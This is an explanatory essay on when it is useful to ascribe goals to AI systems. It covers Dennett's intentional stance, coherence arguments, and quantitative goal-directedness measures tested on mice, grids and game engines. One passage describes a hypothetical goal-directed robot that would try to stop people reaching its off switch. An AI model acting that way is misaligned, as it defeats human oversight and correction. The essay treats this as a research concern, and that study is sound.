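# When It Helps to Say That an AI System Has a Goal

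## What it means to say that a machine has a goal

People often explain a machine's behavior by saying what it wants. They say that a chess program wants to win, that a chatbot is trying to help, or that an AI agent misbehaved because it was after something. These goal descriptions name an outcome that a system pursues and predict that the system will do what brings that outcome about. The habit comes from the way people explain one another, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about how far it applies to machines. AI safety researchers took up the argument because one of their main worries makes sense only for systems that have goals. They worry that a very intelligent system that plans ahead in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal might come to work against the people who built it.

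Some goal descriptions help us predict behaviour. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971), this takes no knowledge of mouse brains or of this mouse's training. It is enough to know that the mouse wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett gave a case at the other extreme. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, which implies that it will stay put. This description doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to match.

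### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance reasons from the thing's material state and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on a hot burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. They can predict that an alarm clock will ring at the hour it was set for without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, that assumption fails, and they have to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do.

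In a summary for Philosophy Now, Dennett describes the intentional stance as the strategy of "interpreting an object as an agent with beliefs, desires and rationality". In his procedure, the predictor treats the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want. The beliefs it ought to have usually include every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then expects it to do whatever serves its wants, given its beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming the agent is perfectly rational and revises this assumption where its performance shows flaws.

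Dennett's example in 1971 was a chess computer. In principle, one could predict its moves by following its program line by line or tracing the currents through its circuits, but the best programs had already become too complex for even their designers to do this. An opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational for a player who wants to win. Dennett calls the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. Predictions from the intentional stance seldom single out one move, but they may cut a long list of legal moves to half a dozen.

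The intentional stance is coarse, but it can predict a great deal. Suppose an eavesdropper hears a woman on the telephone confirm that her husband is coming home early and bringing his boss to dinner, then ask him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The eavesdropper can predict that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Dennett notes that to match that forecast from physics alone, one would have to compute the whole journey, down to the braking at a junction that averted a crash. He argues for the stance because it gives predictive power that nobody could get in practice by another method. Where it gives none, as with the lectern, there is no reason to adopt it.

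Taking the intentional stance can also create expectations that a system does not meet. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that nobody needs the stance for a toaster, because knowing what the lever does is enough, but that people readily adopt it with voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa. If a driver finds the usual road blocked, we expect the driver to look for another. If a robot meant to reach a room cannot open the door, we expect it to try something else, perhaps to ask for help. A program may meet none of these expectations even if it fits the ordinary use of the word "wants".

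### Goals and new circumstances

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that we ascribe a goal to a system to predict how it will behave in a new situation. He compares two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and the position and runs minimax, a procedure that looks ahead through the possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best result if the opponent makes the strongest replies. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. Both players have the same policy, meaning the rule that takes a system from what it observes to what it does, so an observer could never tell them apart by watching ordinary games.

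If we reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player keeps lining up its noughts and loses to any attentive opponent.

Unlike the table player, the minimax player has a world model, an internal representation of how an environment is arranged and what each action would lead to. The model covers only a board of nine squares and a set of rules, but that is enough for the player to work out what to do when the rules change. The table player has only its stored moves. Machine-learning researchers call a situation out of distribution when it differs in kind from those a system met in training, and the reversed game is the equivalent for a table that somebody filled in for the ordinary game. "Trying to win" therefore describes the minimax player in both games, but it describes the table player only in the ordinary game, and only loosely.

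The prediction that most concerns AI safety researchers, that a system will resist being switched off, has the same form. Shah quotes the saying "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" about a robot sent on an errand. If the robot has the goal of delivering coffee, and understands that it can't do so once it is switched off, the goal description implies that it will try to stop anyone who reaches for its off switch. A robot that only replays a memorised route to the kitchen won't try to stop them. Both robots may have fetched a thousand cups without incident, but if nobody reached for the switch during those trips, the record is very weak evidence about how either would react.

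### What a system was built for

The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* discusses an account of goals by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who distinguishes a system's design objective from its own goal. The design objective is whatever the system was built, selected or trained to do well, while its goal, if it has one, is what it pursues. Knowing what a system's makers wanted therefore doesn't settle whether the system has that goal itself. Evolution gave ants and bees instincts that together sustain elaborate societies, but no insect needs any notion of a society to play its part. An image classifier can sort pictures very well without understanding what the sorting is for. A trading program built to gather power could gather a great deal of it by playing the stock market, with no grasp of what its trades do to anyone. In all these cases the design objective explains why the system exists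 and what it is good at, but it doesn't follow that the system would look for another way to the same end if the usual way were closed.

Dennett's method is vulnerable here because it infers a system's goals largely from its design. His rule is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have. Dennett says that on a distant planet full of unfamiliar creatures, we could start ascribing beliefs and desires once we had reason to think that natural selection had been at work, since selection would have fitted the creatures' behaviour to their needs. This inference is reasonable for mice but weaker for a neural network that has scored well on one family of tasks, because many different goals could have led to the same scores, and we don't have enough experience with such systems to say which goals are likely. In a passage that the *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* quotes, Ngo suggests that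 an agent's goals "can be formulated in terms of whatever concepts it possesses". If so, we would have to identify an agent's concepts before we could identify its goals, and nobody yet has a general method for identifying those concepts.

### Why every machine maximises something

Decision theory looks like a way round all this. It replaces talk of wanting with a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes in which a higher number means more preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A by taking each possible outcome o, multiplying its utility by its probability given A, and adding up the results:

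EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

According to well-known arguments, a rational agent must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who will pay a penny for each improvement, can make three trades and end up with the fruit they started with, three pence poorer. Consistent preferences protect against this sort of loss. On this reasoning, a very intelligent machine would presumably not leave itself open to such losses, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore have a goal that it pursues relentlessly.

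Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, rejects the last step, because being a maximiser of some utility function turns out to be no achievement. The proof is short. Take any policy at all, so long as it fixes one action for each situation. Let a history h be the full record of what the system observes and does, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

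A system that follows the policy always ends with a history worth 1, however the world responds, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better than that, and one that might depart from it anywhere along the way does worse. The system therefore maximises U. Nothing in the argument depended on what the policy was. (Shah's own version awards the 1 at each step instead of once for the whole record. That needs a small repair where a single wrong move could lengthen the run and so collect more points later.)

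The textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions* describes a toy agent that must decide whether to check for smoke and whether to call. Even this agent has 1,024 possible policies. One of them is to always check for smoke and never call, which is a poor policy for anyone who cares about fires but is optimal under some utility function.

The construction looks even sillier when we apply it to a robot that twitches at random. If a random number generator drives the robot's arm left or right once a second for twenty seconds, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences. A function that assigns 1 to the sequence the generator produced and 0 to the other 1,048,575 gives the robot's behavior the highest possible score. If the motor burns out after the twelfth second, the right function is one that ranks those twelve twitches followed by stillness highest. Nobody can write down the right function until the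 robot has finished, and it doesn't help us predict the twenty-first second. Losing money wouldn't show that the robot had failed to maximize its function, either. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a creature that just twitches and compares it to an airline's customer, who keeps paying without feeling cheated. A passenger on a round trip ends up where she started with less money, but she is content because she wanted the trip.

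So saying that a system "maximises some utility function" rules out no behaviour unless we restrict which functions count. One restriction is simplicity. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, asks us to imagine sending someone a computer program that predicts the robot. The program could simply print the twitches, or it could model the world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch and choose the ones that score best on a function that rewards exactly what the robot does. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot has no goal worth mentioning. A strong chess program does have one by this test, at least for a human predictor, who can predict its moves better by thinking about how to win than by working through the source code. The choice of programming language changes the lengths being compared by at most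 a fixed constant, and researchers have since built formal measures on comparisons of this kind.

The other restriction is to name the goal before the test. Otherwise, the observer can pick a goal to fit whatever the system did. Suppose an observer claims in advance that the robot wants to twitch as much as it can. If that were true, the robot should guard its power supply and resist being unplugged. A robot that twitches at random does neither, so the claim is false. This restriction seems more practical than the first for large AI systems, since nobody can compute the shortest program that predicts a neural network, but anyone can write down a goal before an experiment. The goal must still be fairly simple, because an observer could write down one with many exceptions.

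Defining utility functions over states of the world, rather than whole histories, would also exclude something, but it would exclude too much, because many ordinary goals concern how a result comes about. There may also be good reasons, independent of the theorems, to expect advanced AI to have goals. If developers grade a system on the outcomes it achieves, they will tend to get one that steers towards outcomes. This argument needs to be supported by evidence about training.

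### Whether there is a fact to find

For Dennett, a system has a goal just when it is useful to describe it as having one. If the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is a true believer in the fullest sense, and its beliefs and desires are those in the most predictive interpretation. His best argument is that everyone already ascribes beliefs and desires to other people this way, with great success and without examining their brains. One objection is that usefulness varies with the user. Shah observes elsewhere that many of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet nobody concludes that laptops are dangerous. Dennett answers that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then succeeds is an objective fact. He adds that success on a large scale requires a lot of the system's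 machinery. A thermostat's controller could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, but if it also had vision, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would soon fit no task except keeping its room warm. This is a good reply, but the laptop example shows that we should also compare a goal description with the best rival anyone has, rather than the best one a particular observer happens to know.

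Others hold that a goal is a fact about a system's internal workings, which outsiders can guess at from its behaviour and confirm by looking inside. The two players of noughts and crosses support this view. They behaved identically until the rules changed, but someone who had looked inside them could have predicted which would cope. Looking inside may also help to identify the goals of clumsy systems, which may pursue an outcome but keep missing it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives a much-cited definition of this kind, in which a system is an optimiser if it searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. But it is hard to find a structure that is present in every system that has a goal and in no others. Shah imagines an agent that searches through its possible actions for one that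 starts with the letter A, and hardly anyone would say that this agent has a goal. Human beings plainly do pursue things, yet nobody has found an explicit goal in the brain from which they derive their actions. The most likely defence of this view is that internal structure is strong evidence of how a system will behave in new situations, even if no single structure defines a goal.

A third group thinks that there is no objective fact here to measure. On this view, goals are part of how we describe a system, not part of the system itself. One commenter under Fernandez's post remarks that a bottle cap keeps the drink in well, that a twitching robot fulfils its purpose perfectly if somebody built it to twitch, and that people perhaps only make up stories about their aims afterwards. History gives the view some support. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods and the complexity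 of living things by a designer, and in each case, as Shah notes, a better explanation replaced the purpose and allowed more detailed predictions. Talk of goals might then mostly show that we don't yet know how something works. Dennett replies with a thought experiment about Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each motion of his fingers. Unless they also see that countless other motions, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern, even though they didn't need it for their predictions. That seems right, but it doesn't settle every case. Dennett himself allows that two interpretations may predict about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. He considers such ties negligible in practice for human beings, but they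 may be common for a machine that people have watched in only one kind of situation.

### Four questions for any case

Four questions help a person decide whether to rely on a particular goal description, whichever of these views they hold.

1. What does the goal predict in a new situation? The answer has to exist before the situation arises. If the observer can only say afterwards that the system must have wanted what it got, the description is worth as much as the lectern's desire to stay put.

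2. What rival description predicts as well? Often it is a description of how the system came about. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. Shah points out that someone who knows this can guess that certain tricks, such as standing still to become invisible, never came up in its practice games, and that it will probably handle them badly. "It wants to win" gives no such warning.

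3. Can an observer tell failure to pursue from failure to know? If the mouse runs straight to the cat, most people will suppose that it hadn't seen the cat. Dennett describes this as the normal order of repair: when a prediction fails we first revise what the agent knew, or how much it wanted each thing, and only later doubt that it is rational. The habit is sensible with mice and people. Without some independent check on what the system knew, though, it will rescue any goal description from any evidence.

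4. Over what range of situations does the description hold? An alarm clock keeps its appointment in most bedrooms and fails in liquid helium. A goal description has such limits too, and it can be excellent inside them. The minimax player will go on trying to win under any rules that someone gives it, and has no way of representing the person who is about to put the board back in its box.

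## A thermostat and a mouse in a maze: measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A goal description is worth using only if it predicts a system's behaviour better than other descriptions do, and for simple systems researchers can measure the difference. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than another path. Newton's laws give the path directly, so the goal adds nothing to the prediction.

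We can predict a thermostat's behaviour almost equally well from a rule (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) or a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting). The two descriptions are about equally simple, and in an ordinary room they make the same predictions. Their predictions differ when the boiler fails. A person who wanted a warm room would shut the window or look for a blanket, but the thermostat keeps calling for heat, as the rule predicts. It has only a temperature reading and a setting, with no model of the room from which to work out what else might help.

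Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as their example of a game-playing computer. This neural network can choose a move from the current position without looking ahead, and it still plays well. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour. So a goal description can help even when a system only reacts, if its reactions are complicated enough and serve one end.

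### Agent or device

To turn these comparisons into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues set two families of hypotheses against each other. A "device" is any rule that takes the system's history of inputs and outputs and gives probabilities for its next output. An "agent" is a utility function together with the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for it, and slips with some fixed probability. Every hypothesis gets a weight before the evidence comes in. In the ideal version the weight is 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule or the utility function, so that each extra bit halves it. The observer then watches the system, works out how probable each hypothesis made the observed actions, and takes the weighted average within each family. If the two families start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

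P(agent, given the actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent and M_device are the two averages.

The weights guard against the trivial utility function, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for goals combined with beliefs. The behaviour of any system that doesn't act by chance is uniquely best if, for example, the system believes that departing from it even once would permanently ruin its chances of success. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to the method in *Agents and Devices*. The natural reply is to penalise longer descriptions, since describing such a belief means specifying the whole behaviour, which usually takes at least as much length as describing the matching device. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework can't determine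 which of the many possible attributions is better.

Penalising length creates its own difficulty. A device can be a program that contains a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never adds more to the penalty than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest that one could also penalise devices for running time. But agent hypotheses would not be penalised for the time spent planning, so nearly everything might look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose doubling the penalty on goals. They call the resulting probability subjective because another observer could reasonably choose other penalties.

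They tested the method on a yellow triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses covered four goals, one for each balloon. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended only on what was in the cell ahead and which way the triangle had last moved. This gives 24 possible situations and, with four possible moves in each, about 280 trillion fixed rules. For the device hypotheses, they calculated the probability of each move from the triangle's earlier reactions instead of measuring the length of each rule. Each move had a probability of 1/4 the first time a situation arose, rising to 2/5 if it had followed that situation once before.

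The table shows each family's surprise, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that family assigned to the triangle's path. Lower is better, and if one family's surprise is 1 lower than another's, it assigned the path about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
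| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the straight run, the odds that the triangle was an agent rather than a device were about 940 to 1. On the roundabout route, it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds for an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1 because the blue balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. The triangle that switched targets counts as an agent only if the agent hypotheses allow for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the surprise of its behaviour under those hypotheses rises to 92.1, and the device explanation fits better.

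Two of the results show how much depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. When the triangle followed the walls, the method strongly favoured the device description. But the four goals on the list didn't include avoiding walls, so the method couldn't test that explanation. It also gave a probability of 0.92 that the randomly moving triangle was a device. Yet assigning every move a probability of 1/4 would have given a total surprise of 138.6 over the hundred steps, lower than either family's. The method has to classify every system as an agent or a device, even when neither description helps.

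### A score for the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use that random guesser as their baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts what the system does than random guessing does. Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, turns left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

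Before we can score "it wants the cheese", we need to know what behaviour it predicts. If we assume a perfectly rational mouse, it predicts the right turn every time, and a single wrong turn has a probability of zero and refutes it. Real animals and machines make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as possible while still achieving that average. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single choice it has the form

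P_β(d given s) = e^(β × U(d, s)) / Σ e^(β × U(d′, s))

where s is the situation, d the action, U(d, s) the expected utility of taking that action there, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. They call this a soft-optimal policy, and β its rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action takes a larger and larger share, and if β is negative the worst action is the most likely. In a sequence of choices, the exponent also has to count what each action makes possible later.

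The score of a policy π for a goal U is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log P_β(D given what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π averages over the situations and actions that the actual policy produces. The first logarithm is higher when the goal description gives a higher probability to what the system did, and the second subtracts the score that random guessing would get. We choose the β that fits the system's behaviour best, so a clumsy system isn't penalised for being imperfect.

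Suppose a mouse turns towards the cheese 90% of the time, and that cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. A soft-optimal mouse turns towards the cheese with probability q = e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The average log score of this prediction is 0.9 × log₂ q + 0.1 × log₂(1 − q), which is highest when q = 0.9, and that requires β = ln 3, or about 1.10. Filling in the numbers gives

0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.469

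A random guesser gives each turn a probability of 1/2 and gets log₂(1/2) = −1. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mouse's score. A run of ten turns with nine towards the cheese is about 40 times as probable if the mouse is pursuing the cheese with this degree of skill as it would be if the mouse turned at random.

A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that turns at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, they get 0.19 (0.28 bits) for that mouse and 0.69 (1 bit) for the perfect one. Their β of ln 2 follows from the same formula.

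A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. The score measures how hard it is to attribute a system's behaviour to chance, and chance is a poor explanation for a mouse that misses the cheese every time. To distinguish seeking from avoiding, one can put a minus sign on scores for performance worse than random.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three things about the measure. First, multiplying all the utilities by the same number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the mouse's utilities from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2 would raise the predicted chance that it turns towards the cheese from 88% to 98%. Second, the score is never below 0 and never above the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each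 one. The maximum for a single two-way choice is therefore 1 bit, and raw scores from a short maze and a long one are not comparable. Third, a system scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect. Every policy then earns the same utility, so the most random policy that earns this much is the fully random one, which predicts behaviour no better than chance.

A thermostat that always switches correctly would score 1 bit per decision for the goal of keeping the room near its setting, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG compares a goal's predictions only with random guessing, and in both cases the goal predicts much better. Comparing the goal with a simple rule, such as "if cold, heat" or "turn towards the smell", requires a method like the one in *Agents and Devices*. Because MEG doesn't test such rules, a high score doesn't show that the mouse has a map of the maze or any other world model.

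### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is. For example, a content recommender might be trying to influence its users' preferences in a direction that nobody has identified. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues compute the score for every utility function in some class and keep the highest score. The observer can define the class by naming the variables that the goal might concern. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent.

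They also exclude the trivial utility function through this choice of variables. If the variables included the system's own actions, and the class of utility functions were rich enough, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. They note that we would therefore learn little by measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes.

In larger environments they use a neural network as the utility function and adjust it, together with β, until the predictions stop improving. This search can stop before it finds the best fit, so it gives only a lower bound on the score. They tested it in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping off a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. With one goal square, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the reward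 it was optimal for. When they widened the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, because more policies now did well and doing well was therefore weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing the goal. When they left the utility function open, the score stayed between 32 and 36 as the goal widened. The optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. Even when a policy is optimal for the objective it was designed for, a narrower goal can describe its behaviour better.

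### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, leave out the particular goal altogether and look at how a policy compares with policies in general. They imagine different ways of producing one. Somebody could draw it at random from all possible policies, or could draw a random reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment or each step between states, and then work out a near-optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio

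G(π) = P(π, if drawn as near-optimal for a random reward) / P(π, if drawn at random)

For example, suppose a mouse has two rooms, A and B, and in each room it can either stay or cross to the other. This gives it four policies: settle in A, settle in B, stay wherever it is, or keep crossing. If we give each room a random reward, one room is always worth more, and the best policy is to settle there. Each settling policy is therefore best half the time, but would be picked only a quarter of the time if we chose a policy at random, so its score is the ratio of the two, which is 2. The other two policies are never best, so they score 0.

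Xu and Rivera prefer sparse reward functions, which are close to zero in all but a few places. A sparse reward is simpler to specify than one that gives every state its own value, so the preference for sparsity plays the same role as the length penalty in *Agents and Devices*. It also favours policies that look far ahead, because the reward may be many steps away. Counting reward functions directly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera generate policies by both methods and train a classifier to tell which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then G = p / (1 − p).

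This method is appealing because it needs no guess about the goal and might take little enough computation to use on large systems, including language models, on which the researchers made a first attempt. Their tests on small artificial environments gave mixed results. In 10,000 random environments with ten states each, the best clue that a policy came from a reward function was that it avoided actions that left it in the same state. The next best was the number of other states it could reach. Both fit the idea that a system with a goal keeps its options open. But in environments where the effects of actions were random and unstructured, the optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so there was little difference for the classifier to detect.

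Xu and Rivera then tried a game in which a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger. They altered 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have lowered its score, but the score stayed about the same. When they replaced actions that kept the taxi in place with actions that moved it, the score rose above that of the original policies. The classifier may have learned to recognise movement more than pursuit of a goal. Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive, and their ratio is more convincing as a definition than as a measurement until someone gets clearer results.

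### Mazes without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures like these fail if we change the mouse example. They first remove the cheese. Every strategy is then as good as any other, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese optimally, and any agent would seem to be directed towards anything it can't influence. Next, they replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move.

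The mouse in the empty maze and the stone both score 0, because of the result about goals that a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote but reply that 0 is then also the highest available score, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. That is true only in the sense that they are all equally undirected. The objection is still partly right, because a mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze may well be looking for cheese, yet it scores 0 for getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals, and in this case an experimenter can look for evidence by putting the cheese back.

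Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They think the result about influence may not apply here, depending on how one formalises the situation, because the mouse's choices lead to different states. But the proof uses only the fact that every policy earns the same utility. That is also true here if the goal is to end up in the black hole, so the score is 0. If the goal is to get there quickly, the mouse's turns may matter and the score can rise, but that is a different goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also see a possible remedy in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025), which compares an agent's performance with the best it could manage using the abilities it has.

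The objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry. We can add a condition to any goal stated as a list of conditions and get a different goal that still fits everything the mouse has done so far. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the mouse's movements affect its hunger only by way of the cheese, its score for the cheese is at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. This holds even if the mouse is motivated only by hunger, so within that maze the measure can't show whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake or as a means to relieve hunger.

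An experimenter can distinguish between some of these goals by changing the conditions, for instance by offering mozzarella or feeding the mouse first, but no finite set of experiments will distinguish between them all. This is a serious problem for prediction only when the remaining goals disagree in a situation that we care about and can't test. Goals that agree in every situation we care about lead to the same forecasts there.

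In Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation, two mice each smell the cheese, observe what the other decides and move at the same moment. Each mouse's choice now depends on the other's. MEG requires a causal diagram without loops, so none of the propositions helps. If mouse A turns away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and this depends on what A thinks B will do. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but only after someone has decided whether the mice are partners or competitors, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

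One way to reduce the difficulty is to hold mouse B's policy fixed and treat B as part of the maze, which scores A against that particular opponent. Another is to divide time into smaller steps and let each mouse react to what the other did in the previous step, which removes the loop but multiplies the number of cases to consider. Neither method would show how A behaves once B starts to learn, so the objection stands, and it matters for software agents that deal with people and with one another.

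### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that "goal-directedness cannot claim to be an objective measure". They think a score shows only how well a system fits the model that somebody has chosen for it. They don't expect looking inside the system to give a better measure. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese internally, and two systems might pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. They admit that this may be due to the classifiers they used, and a failure on simple networks with made-up data is weak evidence about goals in general.

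Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different route in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can call a system an agent without first deciding where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system.

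The score does depend on our choices, as the list of four balloons showed. In the two rooms, "keep crossing" scores 0 only because we put the rewards on the rooms and not on the crossings. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score depends heavily on the variables one selects. But once two people have agreed on the maze, the options and the goal, they will both find that the mouse that is right 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits. Similarly, a car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but we can still measure it objectively. The comparison isn't perfect, since physics has a rule for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another and nobody has one for goals. Still, it supports a more modest conclusion than the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests. There is no single answer to how goal-directed a system is, but there can be an objective answer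 to how well a stated goal predicts its behaviour in a stated environment. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this when they say that the measures are not fundamentally misguided, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

MEG describes a system only in the situations it meets in a stated environment, which is the greater problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour in new circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate a true goal from one that merely happens to fit, but leave this to future work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which such experiments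 could in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone. The observer must see everything and be free to design the environments, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and carry its goal over to each new environment without error. Agents built from language models are unlikely to meet those conditions.

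## Chess and Go engines: winning as a goal that stops at the board

We have to guess less about what a chess or Go engine wants than what the mouse wants, because we know the engine was designed to win, and the strongest engines choose each move by working out where it might lead. "It wants to win" is about as good as any goal description of a machine, so we can use engines to see how far such a description can be trusted and where it fails even under good conditions.

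### How an engine chooses a move

Stockfish, a leading chess engine, looks ahead much as the minimax player did in noughts and crosses, but chess has too many continuations for any computer to follow them all to the end of the game. Stockfish therefore stops some way ahead, estimates how good the position is at that point, and works back to the move that does best against the strongest replies. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trace these estimates to a fast neural network that learned from an earlier Stockfish, which relied on human rules of thumb. The estimates come in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula turns them into a chance of winning:

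win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn gives about 59%, and an advantage of three pawns about 75%.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches more selectively. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The search repeatedly walks from the current position down through the continuations it has already examined until it reaches a new one. It asks the network to evaluate that position and updates the averages for the moves that led there. Each walk counts as one visit. At every step of a walk, the search takes the move a with the highest

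Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where s is the position, Q the average value found so far after the move, P the policy's probability for it, N(s) the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) the number that tried this move, and c a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with an average value of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.5, so that move scores about 0.61. It has tried another only 4 times, with an average value of 0.50 and a policy probability of 0.1, and that move scores 0.70. The search tries the second move next, even though its average value is slightly lower so far. When the search has used up its visits, the engine normally plays the move it visited most.

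*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes similar training for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo plays itself, then adjusts its policy to match the moves its search chose and its value estimates to match who won. Better networks make the search stronger, which in turn gives the networks better examples to learn from.

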